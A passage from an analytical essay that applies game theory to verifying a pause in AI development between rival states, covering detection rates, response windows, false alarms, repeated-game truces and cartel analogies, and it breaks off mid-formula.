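Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They discuss agreements that rely on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders what the chips had been doing. Their model represents timing with one number, the chance that the first state to defect wins the race. This chance stays near one half if a rival detects the violation quickly, but it may be much higher if the defector has time to build a lead. If mutual restraint is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, restraint is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie do not say how fast detection would have to be to keep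 the chance below the limit, and Gan's model is more useful for that question.

### The price of timely detection

Gan considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind, both deciding whether to join a 36-month pause. The payoffs are those already introduced (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0, S = 0.6). The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both states race and each gets 1.0. If it accepts, each state's payoff immediately falls by 27*m*, and then each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race in secret.

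When one state races, proof of it turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings per month. The chance that no finding arrives within *w* months is e^(−mw), so the chance of detection in time is

d = 1 − e^(−mw)

A finding within the window lets the other state restart its own program, and both then get the payoff from mutual racing. Without one, the racer gets the full 3.2. A secret race is therefore worth 1.0 plus a further 2.2 if no finding comes in time, and restraint is worth 1.0 plus 1.5 for certain. Both states pay the monitoring cost either way, so it drops out of this comparison, and the rival holds back if

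2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the stationary leader, so *w* is 12 and *m* must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, there is one finding every 31 months on average, which gives the 32 percent chance of detection mentioned earlier.

Each state must also prefer the agreement to racing after paying for monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than mutual racing, so 27*m* can be at most 1.5, and *m* at most 0.0556. Cooperation is possible when *m* is between the minimum needed for deterrence and this maximum. The two bounds are equal when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. If the rival could complete a breakout faster, monitoring good enough to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

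A 32 percent chance of detection is low by the standards of arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites the IAEA safeguards target of about 90 percent for significant diversions of nuclear material. In Gan's model, 90 percent detection within 12 months would require *m* = 0.19 and cost each state about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The highest detection probability the two states would pay for at the start of the pause is 49 percent. Gan states explicitly that the 32 percent threshold is a standard for incentives only, and a state that raced anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that also wanted protection against a rival's miscalculation would need far more monitoring.

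Whether real monitoring could produce even one finding every 31 months depends mostly on how well it detects secret sites. Inspectors could find violations more often than that at declared data centers, according to the inspection model above, but a racing state would probably work elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. According to the survey, a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) would be difficult to hide, but nobody could rule one out with full confidence. Nobody has measured *m*, and it may differ a good deal between countries.

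### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's scenario, a pause in AI development stops research on new capabilities but not the construction of data centers. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower breaks out late in the pause, it has the same distance to cover as it would have had at the beginning, but far more chips.

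The follower's progress in the model comes from its own research and from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of that progress. It closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower approaches a leader that is standing still. This is why a six-month lag takes 12 months to close at the start of the pause. The follower has to close the last part of the gap through its own research, which growing compute speeds up.

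| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The required chance of detection is 32 percent in every row, but the time allowed for detection changes. The window passes the critical length at month 18.9, and after that each state would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring. The leader is still exactly as far ahead as on the first day, so nothing visible marks the change. An inspection standard fixed at the outset fails because the time allowed for detection does not stay fixed. If the treaty required detection within a year, a finding ten months after a breakout at month 12 would meet the standard, but the follower would have overtaken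 the leader more than a month earlier.

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation can hold through month 31.8. By then the remaining pause is shorter than the time a breakout would take, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin at all. Slow responses also shorten the agreement. At the baseline cost, it fails at month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if the leader needs one month to restart its program after a finding, and at month 10.9 if the leader needs two. It also fails at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months.

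The states can offset some of this by making restraint more valuable. Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during the pause falls by about a third if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader and both verify it. The lower risk raises the payoff C to 2.6, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window is for the baseline case, in which the follower has little computing power and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan also considers more capable followers, keeping the six-month lag. If diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81, the window starts at 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. A follower with the leader's compute and no need for diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the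 baseline, which neither state would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper. At half the baseline cost, the agreement could start, because the 4.4-month window exceeds the 3.45 months required.

If two states have equal capabilities, one that races is ahead from the first day, so the window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to decide the contest. If a lead equal to the first six months of progress at full speed is enough, no agreement can be sustained. If it takes 12 months' worth, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Nobody knows the right figure for superintelligence. Proponents of an intelligence recursion think a few months might be enough, and with these payoffs, two equal states that both believed this could not sustain a pause.

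A large gap gives the leader time to notice a breakout, which complicates the common intuition that parity is stabilizing. But it also gives the leader less reason to accept a pause. In Gan's model, the shares of control each side expects after an open race have the opposite effect from the longer detection window. If the leader expects 55 percent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to race, and the date comes at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

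### What the dates depend on

Gan warns that the dates depend on the chosen inputs, and they change substantially when those inputs change. If the payoff from racing unanswered were 4.0 instead of 3.2 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the required detection probability would rise from 32 to 50 percent. The critical window would then be about 12.5 months, longer than the follower's window on the first day.

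The model also makes the strong assumption that a racer has won once it passes the leader's stationary position. In Gan's simulation, a follower that races from the start overtakes a leader that waits for the full 36 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage of development first, at month 39.6. A breakout achieves little unless the racer can use its temporary lead while it lasts, for instance to disable the other side's program.

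Under the scenario's own catastrophe risks, an immediate race is so dangerous that the leader would not restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible. The threat can therefore support cooperation only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan doesn't explain how the two states would get through the first six months.

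The game covers a single round of decisions, with no renewals and no later punishment for cheating. Repeated dealings might make restraint easier, because each state would have more to lose. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. For sabotage deterrence, the most important assumption is that findings are always true. Gan notes that false findings could make an agreement harder, but leaves them to richer models.

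### Adding false alarms

A small extension, not in Gan's paper, adds false alarms to the model. Suppose false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of φ per month during the 36-month pause, and each one sends both states back to racing, as a true finding does. The pause then lasts all 36 months with probability e^(−36φ), so restraint is worth 1.0 + 1.5e^(−36φ) before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

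A state that races at the start faces true findings at rate *m* and false alarms at rate φ, but only for the 12 months it needs. Its secret race is worth 1.0 plus 2.2e^(−12(m + φ)). Comparing the two gives a new lower bound on monitoring, and the cost gives a new upper bound:

m ≥ 0.0319 + 2φ

27m ≤ 1.5e^(−36φ)

The 2φ appears because a state that holds back is exposed to false alarms for 36 months and a racer for only 12. Because the racer avoids two thirds of the exposure, more monitoring is needed to deter racing. False alarms also make the agreement less valuable, so the states will pay for less monitoring even though they need more.

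| False alarms | Chance of at least one in 36 months | Findings needed per month | Most the states will pay for | Supportable at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| One in 40 years | 7% | 0.036 | 0.052 | Yes |
| One in 20 years | 14% | 0.040 | 0.048 | Yes |
| One in 10 years | 26% | 0.049 | 0.041 | No |

The bounds cross at φ of about 0.0062, or roughly one false alarm in 13 years, which gives the pause about a 20 percent chance of ending because of a mistake. Rarer false alarms shorten the agreement. With one false alarm in about 42 years, the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to about month 16.

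The longer the pause, the lower the rate of false alarms it can survive. Gan's paper is partly a test of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified five-year pause by the United States and China. Over those 60 months, the same calculation allows only about one false alarm every 25 years. Halving the cost of monitoring would help a good deal, allowing a 36-month pause to survive one false alarm every five years and a bit.

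These figures assume that φ does not depend on *m*, which is optimistic, because more inspectors, satellites and informants would produce more mistaken reports as well as more true ones. If false alarms instead arrive at a fixed fraction of the rate *m*, cooperation fails at the baseline cost once that fraction exceeds about one seventh. If the fraction reaches one half, no amount of monitoring deters racing, however cheap it is, because a state that holds back for 36 months is as likely to set off an alarm as one that races for 12. The gap between *d* and *f*, on which deterrence depended in the single encounter, is then zero.

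Suppose the response is harsher than Gan's restart, and sabotage and retaliation leave both states with 0 instead of 1.0 after any alarm, true or false. A secret race is then less attractive, and without false alarms *m* need only be 0.0206 at the start. But each false alarm does more damage. The two effects nearly cancel, so the highest tolerable rate barely changes, to one false alarm in about 12 years. Without commitment, though, the threat would not be credible, because a state would get 0.6 by falling behind and 0 by carrying out the threat.

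Checking alarms before acting on them is more promising, but a check uses up part of the window. If it takes a month, the follower's window effectively shrinks from 12 months to 11. If the check also clears up half of all false alarms, and those are treated as if they had never been raised, the tolerable rate rises from one false alarm in 13 years to one in about eight years. The check is therefore worth the delay at the start of the pause. By month 18 the window is only 7.1 months, and a month's delay would leave less than the critical 6.89 months even if there were no false alarms.

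## Repeated rivalry with a signal that both sides see

Gan's two states decide only once whether to race, and the inspection games also covered a single encounter. Governments face each other year after year, so a rival can respond later to a state that races today. This gives both sides more to lose. Repetition also changes the problem that undermined the threat of sabotage in a single encounter, where a deterrer that knew every alarm was false had no reason to strike. Economists have studied both effects mostly in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high although each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others. They proved the general results below for firms and business partners. Applying them to AI rivals is an extension, and the numbers are illustrations that reuse the payoffs of Gan's pause (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0, S = 0.6).

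### When each side sees every move

Suppose two states play the racing game every year and each sees what the other did. Both plan to hold back until someone races, and to race forever after that, a strategy economists call grim trigger. It is easiest to compare payoffs as averages that weight each year by the discount factor δ, so that a state with 2.5 every year has an average of 2.5. A state that breaks the truce gets 3.2 in the first year and 1.0 in every later one, which averages 3.2(1 − δ) + 1.0δ. Restraint is at least as good if

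δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32

This is also the minimum detection probability in Gan's pause, where the loss came only if the rival noticed in time, whereas here it always comes but a year late. If δ reflects only the chance that the contest is still open next year, a state would race once it believed superintelligence had more than a 68 percent chance of settling the contest within a year.

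The threat is credible because neither state gains by stopping alone once both expect a race. More generally, under the folk theorem, which *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) credits to Fudenberg and Maskin, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each better off than the others could force it to be. Mutual restraint is one such outcome, but perpetual racing also remains an equilibrium, as in Gan's pause.

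With perfect information nobody races, so the punishment never happens. Economists found this unconvincing as a description of cartels, because cartels do have price wars.

### Price wars among firms that never cheat

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explained price wars with a model in which firms cannot see one another's output. They all see the market price, which falls when total output rises but also when demand happens to be weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger. For a fixed number of periods after that, they all produce as much as they would without a cartel, and then they restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduced would earn more immediately but make a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, and no firm overproduces.

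Every price war in the model is therefore a false alarm, caused by weak demand rather than cheating. The firms can work this out, but they start the price war anyway, because no firm can gain by restricting output alone during one. And if firms ignored low prices whenever they were sure that no one had cheated, they would ignore all low prices, since they are always sure. Overproducing would then carry no penalty, and the cartel would collapse.

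For AI rivals, the equivalent of a low price might be a jump in the world price of advanced chips, which both governments see and neither can trace to a buyer. Under Green and Porter's logic, both would resume racing for a while, even though each is confident that the other had held back. This avoids the problem in the inspection game because both states return to racing together, and neither would want to hold back alone. A sabotage strike is different because the state that launches it bears the consequences of a wrongful attack by itself. Repetition can support the strike only if failing to launch it would leave the state worse off later, for instance because the rival would take an unanswered alarm as permission to race.

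Both governments would also be tempted to agree to skip the punishment and avoid a pointless race. If they could always do so, neither would fear the next alarm, and both would lose their reason for restraint.

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars help hold a cartel together in some industries, whereas observers had usually read a sudden price war as a sign that the agreement was breaking down. Green and Porter's example was the American rail freight industry in the 1880s. Estimates close to Porter's for that cartel imply a 2.5 percent chance of a price war starting in any normal week and wars lasting ten weeks, or about one war a year. By analogy, a single burst of racing or sabotage between AI powers would not prove that deterrence had failed or that it was working.

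Green and Porter say that few industries fit their assumptions. One assumption is that conditions are stable over time, which fits AI poorly because each year's models change the value of racing. Another is that firms cannot single out one member for punishment. Green and Porter add that a cartel does best by restricting output a little less than a monopolist would, because that reduces the temptation to cheat and the need for price wars. Looser limits on AI development might help rivals in the same way.

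### What a shared alarm costs

A simple version with one alarm shows how much harm monitoring errors do. Each year both states see whether the alarm has gone off. It goes off with probability *f* if both hold back and *d* if one of them races, but it does not show which state raced. After an alarm, both switch to racing permanently with probability *x* and otherwise continue as before. A public random draw could decide whether they switch, but a race of fixed length would work equally well in place of this random punishment.

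Let V be a state's average payoff while the truce holds. A state that holds back gets C this year. The truce then continues unless an alarm starts a race, which happens with probability *fx* and costs the state V − R:

V = (1 − δ)C + δ[V − fx(V − R)]

A state that raced would get T instead of C, but would face an alarm with probability *d* instead of *f*. It gains nothing by racing if

(1 − δ)(T − C) ≤ δ(d − f)x(V − R)

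The left side is the immediate gain from racing, and the right side is the extra loss it can expect later. Every race that a false alarm starts is pure waste, so the best truce uses the smallest *x* that still deters, which makes the two sides equal. Substituting this into the equation for V gives

V = C − f(T − C)/(d − f)

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, derives the same formula, with different payoffs, for two business partners who see only whether their joint result was good or bad. He shows that the formula gives the highest payoff possible in any equilibrium where both partners always behave alike.

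Because *x* is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the states must also be patient enough:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − C)/[(d − f)(V − R)]

The table works this out for a detection probability of 0.6.

| False-alarm probability *f* | Best average payoff V | Lowest δ that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 2.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.97 |

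In the first row, the alarm misses four races in ten and restraint is still worth the full 2.5. If the only errors are missed detections, the states just need more patience, whereas false alarms reduce the value of restraint. Once *f* passes about 0.41, V falls below the 1.0 that the states get from racing all the time, however patient they are. Restraint is possible only if the ratio *f/d* is below (C − R)/(T − R), or 68 percent.

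If δ is again the chance that the rivalry is still open next year, a δ of 0.51 means a government expects it to last about two years, and a δ of 0.97 means about 36 years. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years could support a truce in the second row of the table but not in the last.

V does not depend on δ. Patient states need to punish less often, but they also mind each punishment more, and the two effects cancel. With yearly periods, *f* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the states need to race for a little over a year after each alarm, or two years if they can only race for whole years. With two-year races, truces last ten years on average, so the states spend two years in every twelve racing because of false alarms. At *f* = 0.4 and δ = 0.98, they have to race for 62 years after each alarm, and truces last two and a half years on average. This is still an equilibrium, but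 the states race almost all the time.

The same formula shows when a looser limit on AI development would be worthwhile. Suppose *f* is 0.3, and a looser limit lowers C to 2.4 but reduces the gain from racing to 0.4, down from 0.7. V then rises from 1.8 to 2.0.

### Strong evidence and heavy punishment

R does not appear in the formula for V either, so a harsher punishment cannot make a truce more valuable, though it can make one possible for less patient states. If the two sides responded to an alarm by sabotaging each other, with a payoff of 0 to each, instead of by racing, with a payoff of 1.0, the required δ at *f* = 0.1 would fall from 0.51 to 0.37.

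It is hard to get states to carry out a punishment that hurts them more than ordinary racing. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti solved the equivalent problem for cartels in 1986. As *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) summarizes their result, the best symmetric cartel has only two regimes, collusion and a price war, and firms deliberately overproduce in the price war because very low prices make a return to collusion more likely. Rival states might likewise carry out mutual sabotage if it made a return to a truce more likely, although it seems unlikely that two governments would bomb each other's data centers to restore trust.

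Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, generalized the method. They call a set of payoffs self-generating if players can achieve each payoff in it by choosing suitable actions now and promising future payoffs that also belong to the set. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. In the truce above, the payoffs 2.36 and 1.0 form such a set. Racing now and promising 1.0 later gives 1.0, while holding back now and promising 2.36 unless an alarm leads to the race gives 2.36. Abreu and colleagues also found that the best equilibria can be "bang-bang", meaning that they move only between extreme payoffs.

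This affects how much evidence a government should demand before responding. It could respond mildly to many weak alarms or severely to a few strong ones. In the cartel model, responding to weak alarms is usually less efficient, because weak evidence doesn't distinguish well between cheating and bad luck. The four indicators of racing from the inspection game show how large this effect is, if the two states share one set of indicators and respond together.

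| Indicators needed for an alarm | *d* | *f* | Best average payoff V | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| Two | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.48 | 0.03 | 2.46 | 0.52 |
| Four | 0.13 | 0.002 | 2.49 | 0.79 |

Waiting for all four indicators failed to deter in a single encounter, but in a repeated rivalry patient states can deter this way and lose almost nothing. The ratio of *d* to *f* determines V, and it rises from under 2 to 81 as the standard of evidence gets stricter. Impatient states have to act on weaker evidence and make more mistakes. As before, the figures assume that the indicators err independently.

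### Alarms that show who raced

Much of this waste arises because both states suffer after an alarm. If the alarm identified the racer, the states could make the racer compensate the other state, and no value would be lost. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that with noisy public signals and sufficient patience, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its guaranteed minimum can be equilibrium payoffs. Their main condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must never produce the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other. A single alarm that responds equally to either state's racing fails this condition. Wolitzky explains that, in a partnership, a payment from the first partner to the second after a bad signal would discourage the first from shirking but encourage the second to shirk in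 the hope of being paid.

Suppose instead that a separate alarm monitors each state, and that a state pays its rival a fixed amount whenever the alarm monitoring it goes off. Following Wolitzky's example, the payment must be at least (T − C)/(d − f) for the extra payments a racer expects to cancel its gain. That is 1.4 at *f* = 0.1 and 3.5 at *f* = 0.4. If neither state races, each pays as often as it receives on average, so the payments cancel and both states keep the full 2.5. If refusing to pay led to permanent racing, a δ of 0.48 would be enough to make states pay at *f* = 0.1, and 0.70 at *f* = 0.4. With the shared alarm and *f* = 0.4, the states got 1.1 and needed a δ of 0.97.

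Separate alarms don't help if the response is still collective. If each state has its own alarm with *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, and both return to racing when either alarm sounds, V is 2.20, lower than the 2.36 from a single shared alarm, because there are now two sources of mistakes. The problem grows with the number of parties. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) found that in large groups, near-symmetric schemes, in which members are rewarded and punished together, can sustain cooperation only under much more severe restrictions.

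A cartel of companies that produced lysine, an amino acid, learned the value of attribution. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that its members began by setting a target price. When prices fell, European producers blamed the American company ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers." ADM was in fact overproducing, but the others could not prove it from the price. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

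Some evidence shows which side is racing, such as an inspection of a declared data center or satellite images of a large new site. Other evidence does not, such as world chip prices or a cluster rented through companies in a third country. When the evidence identifies a suspect, that state could compensate its rival with money or chips, or by pausing for a year while the rival advances. With the payoffs used here, a pause lowers the suspect's payoff by 1.9 and raises the rival's by 0.7, for a joint loss of 1.2, compared with 3.0 in a year of mutual racing. Few governments would accept such a penalty if a year's lead could decide the contest.

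### Forgiveness

Game theorists have also asked how forgiving a state should be if it follows a simpler rule. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which a state holds back at first and then copies whatever its rival last appeared to do. This works well without noise, but one false alarm can set off a cycle of retaliation. If the first state races for a year because of a false alarm, the second races the next year in response, the first races the year after that, and they keep taking turns until another error interrupts them. Each state's payoff alternates between 3.2 and 0.6, an average of 1.9, when both could have had 2.5.

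Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used computer tournaments, simulation and mathematical analysis to compare three strategies for coping with noise. A player using generous tit-for-tat sometimes leaves a defection unpunished. A player using contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for its own mistaken defection without retaliating in turn. A player using Pavlov changes its choice whenever its last payoff was low. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

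Generosity has a limit, which Per Molander studied in 1985. With Gan's payoffs and perfect information, a very patient rival gains 0.7 by racing once and loses 1.9 if the other state answers, so a state must answer at least 37 percent of races and can forgive the rest. With noise, it can forgive much less. If *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1, one year of racing raises the chance of an alarm by only 50 percentage points, so the state must answer at least 74 percent of alarms. Many races already go unanswered because they are missed, so a state with poor intelligence cannot be as generous as one with perfect information.

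Retaliation also has to be worthwhile for the state that carries it out. Under generous tit-for-tat, a state that retaliates after an alarm gains 0.7 at once but can expect to lose at least that much when its rival retaliates in turn. Contrition solves this because the accused state does not retaliate, so the first state keeps its gain.

Wu and Axelrod, however, studied mistakes in carrying out a choice, where the offender knows it is at fault. A state accused by a false alarm knows it did nothing, so under ordinary contrition it would see the retaliation as unprovoked. A public signal can avoid this problem because both states know the alarm sounded, and the accused can accept one round of retaliation whether or not it was guilty. After a false alarm, its government would have to explain to its own public why it was accepting a penalty it did not deserve.

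### Why faster reactions can hurt

Detecting and responding faster helps a deterrer that has perfect information, but when signals are noisy, responding faster can make cooperation harder, because a government that reacts more often has less evidence for each decision. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes: making players more patient, shortening the time for which they must stick to an action, and shortening the delay before they receive accumulated information. All three have the same effect under perfect information, but their effects differ when signals are noisy.

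Which happens depends on the kind of signal. Suppose the evidence is sudden news of racing, such as the discovery of a hidden data center. Suppose also that such reports come at an average rate of 0.6 a year if a state races and 0.1 a year, all of them false, if both hold back. Reviewing monthly instead of yearly then leaves the ratio of *d* to *f* close to six and raises the best payoff slightly, from 2.31 to 2.36. In Pearce and colleagues' model, too, limited cooperation survives frequent action if the signals are bad news.

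Suppose instead that the evidence confirms restraint. Clean inspection reports arrive three times a year on average if both states hold back, and once a year if either races, because a racer can still pass some inspections at its declared sites. The only sign of racing is a review period without a clean report.

| Time between reviews | Chance of no clean report if one state races (*d*) | Chance if both hold back (*f*) | Best average payoff V |
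|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.37 | 0.05 | 2.39 |
| Six months | 0.61 | 0.22 | 2.09 |
| Three months | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| One month | 0.92 | 0.78 | No truce possible |

A year without a clean report is suspicious, but a month without one is normal, so states that punished every such month would be racing most of the time. At these rates, a truce is impossible if reviews are less than about ten weeks apart, however patient the states are.

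States could recover some of the benefit, but not all of it, by checking often and releasing the results once a year. A state that can change course at any time might race for only a few weeks, which would barely affect the annual count, and deterring this lowers the best payoff from 2.39 to about 2.15. The scheme also requires that nobody learn the results early. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that a cartel whose members see interim prices cannot simply pool two periods' evidence, because a firm that has seen a good first period will feel free to overproduce in the second. Similarly, a state that knew it had passed its inspection in March could race until December.

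Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that two competing firms cannot collude if noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, the firms can respond to it quickly, and the signals depend only on total output. This holds even if the firms can pay each other. Over a short period, the price barely reflects what either firm did, so the firms would start price wars by mistake often enough to erase all the benefits of colluding. Very long periods are also bad because a cheater gains more before the other firm responds, so an intermediate interval works best. For AI, continuous evidence might be total electricity use or the price of chips. A government that reacted to every movement in such figures would be reacting mostly to noise.

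*Lecture 8* (2024) presents a general result, proved by Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya in 2023, about how patience and information trade off. In any equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private, the gain from deviating is at most the square root of the product of three quantities: patience, measured as δ/(1 − δ); the variation in payoffs over time; and the detectability of the deviation. For a single alarm, detectability is (d − f)²/[f(1 − f)]. Going from yearly to monthly periods raises the patience term about twelvefold for a patient state. In the examples above, detectability falls about sevenfold for sudden news of racing but 18-fold for clean reports, so the greater patience outweighs the loss of information only in the first case.

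A deterrer that relies on confirmations of restraint would therefore prefer to wait before judging them, but the response window may be too short. A rival that starts racing just after a review goes undetected until the next one. By month 24 of Gan's pause, a yearly review would come too late to catch a breakout, and the more frequent reviews that could catch one would produce far more false alarms.

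## Races that one side can win outright

Every truce in the repeated game depends on the states being able to punish a race in a later year, and superintelligence might make that impossible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike.

If both states knew which year would be the last, both would race in that year because neither would have any future cooperation to lose. Since both foresee this, the threat to race in the last year deters nobody in the year before, so both race then too. The same argument applies to each earlier year back to the present, so restraint fails from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. An uncertain ending leaves more room for restraint, depending on how likely a secret race is to succeed and how much the winner gets.

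### When winning ends the rivalry

The following condition extends the truce with a public alarm and does not come from a published race model. Leave out false alarms for now, and suppose that an alarm makes both states race permanently. A state that races secretly for a year has a chance *h* of winning outright before its rival can respond, after which it receives a prize W every year from then on. If it doesn't win, an alarm sounds with probability *d* and both states get R from then on. If no alarm sounds, the truce continues as though nothing had happened. The racer's average payoff is

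(1 − δ)T + δ[hW + (1 − h)(dR + (1 − d)C)]

Restraint pays C. For very patient states δ is close to 1, so the first year's T hardly matters, and restraint is at least as good if

(1 − h)d(C − R) ≥ h(W − C)

The left side is the lasting loss a racer risks, and the right side is the lasting gain it might make. With C = 2.5 and R = 1.0 as before, the table shows the largest prize at which two very patient states would still hold back from racing.

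| Yearly chance that a secret race wins (*h*) | Largest W if *d* = 0.6 | Largest W if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.6 | 151.0 |
| 5% | 19.6 | 31.0 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Perfect detection has limited value because an alarm is useless once the race is over. A harsher punishment has the same limit. If mutual sabotage left both states with 0 after an alarm, the figures for *d* = 0.6 would rise only to those in the last column. The response window matters more. As it shrinks, *h* rises, and a truce can fail even if neither side's intelligence has got worse.

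Patience does little to deter a race that one side can win outright. In an ordinary repeated game, a racer gains for one year and loses for many, so a patient enough state holds back even if the alarm is poor. When a side can win outright, the gain also lasts. Moving from δ = 0.9 to perfect patience raises the largest tolerable prize at *h* = 5 percent only from 18.0 to 19.6.

When there are false alarms, too much patience can make a truce fail. Suppose *h* is 5 percent, W is 6, *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1, and the two states respond together to a shared alarm. The truce then works only if δ is between about 0.63 and 0.94. Below that range, the states care too little about the future. Above it, the truce fails because the prize for winning is lasting, so each alarm has to trigger a lasting loss to offset it. A state that looks far enough ahead expects a false alarm sooner or later, so the truce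 is worth little more to it than the race that will follow. Rarer false alarms move the upper limit closer to 1 but don't remove it.

How large W might be depends partly on what restraint means. In Gan's payoffs, the state that wins control alone gets 3.2, and at W = 3.2 restraint survives unless *h* exceeds 56 percent. A higher value of control raises C and R as well as W, because Gan assumes that two states that hold back will eventually split control. Even if control were worth so much that nothing else mattered, Gan's formulas would still allow restraint up to an *h* of about 20 percent. A W of 20 with a C of 2.5 fits a different situation, in which restraint means that neither state ever gets the technology. Two states that expected to share superintelligence later could therefore tolerate much more risk of a breakout than two that had agreed to forgo it.

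### Races with a random end date

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models a race between two countries that ends when one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for people in most or all economically and militarily relevant thinking. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a higher payoff than the other. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the danger of catastrophe.

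Let *g* be a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, which is the difference in value between first and second place multiplied by the increase in its chance of coming first. If the countries choose only once and *g* exceeds *c*, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* exceeds *g*, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, that would be true only if both governments thought the shared danger outweighed the advantage of accelerating alone.

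The second version of the model runs over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, *q* in the notation used here, and the game then ends. Until it arrives, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Call these *u* per round if both hold back, *v* if both accelerate and *z* for a country that accelerates alone. Under grim trigger, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint holds if

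c + (u − v)(1 − q)/q > qg + (1 − q)(z − v)

The interim returns can matter more than the catastrophe. In an illustrative case, *c* is zero, *u*, *v* and *z* are 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2, and a round lasts a year. If AGI is ten years away on average, restraint survives any *g* up to 115. The limit falls to 21 at five years, 4.6 at three and 0.8 at two.

These results require *u* to be larger than *v*, so that both countries earn more in the interim if both go slowly. This is doubtful for AI, because faster development usually brings better products and more revenue sooner. If acceleration brought higher interim returns, a long wait for AGI would make restraint harder to sustain. If the pace made no difference to interim returns, the condition would reduce to *c* > *qg*. This is easier to meet than the one-shot condition because a defector can exploit its head start for only one round before the rival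 also accelerates.

Abraham and colleagues assume complete information, and a defector's rival always learns of the defection after one round. They note that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating. Missed detections are easy to add if interim returns are equal and the rival notices acceleration with probability *d* each round. Restraint then requires

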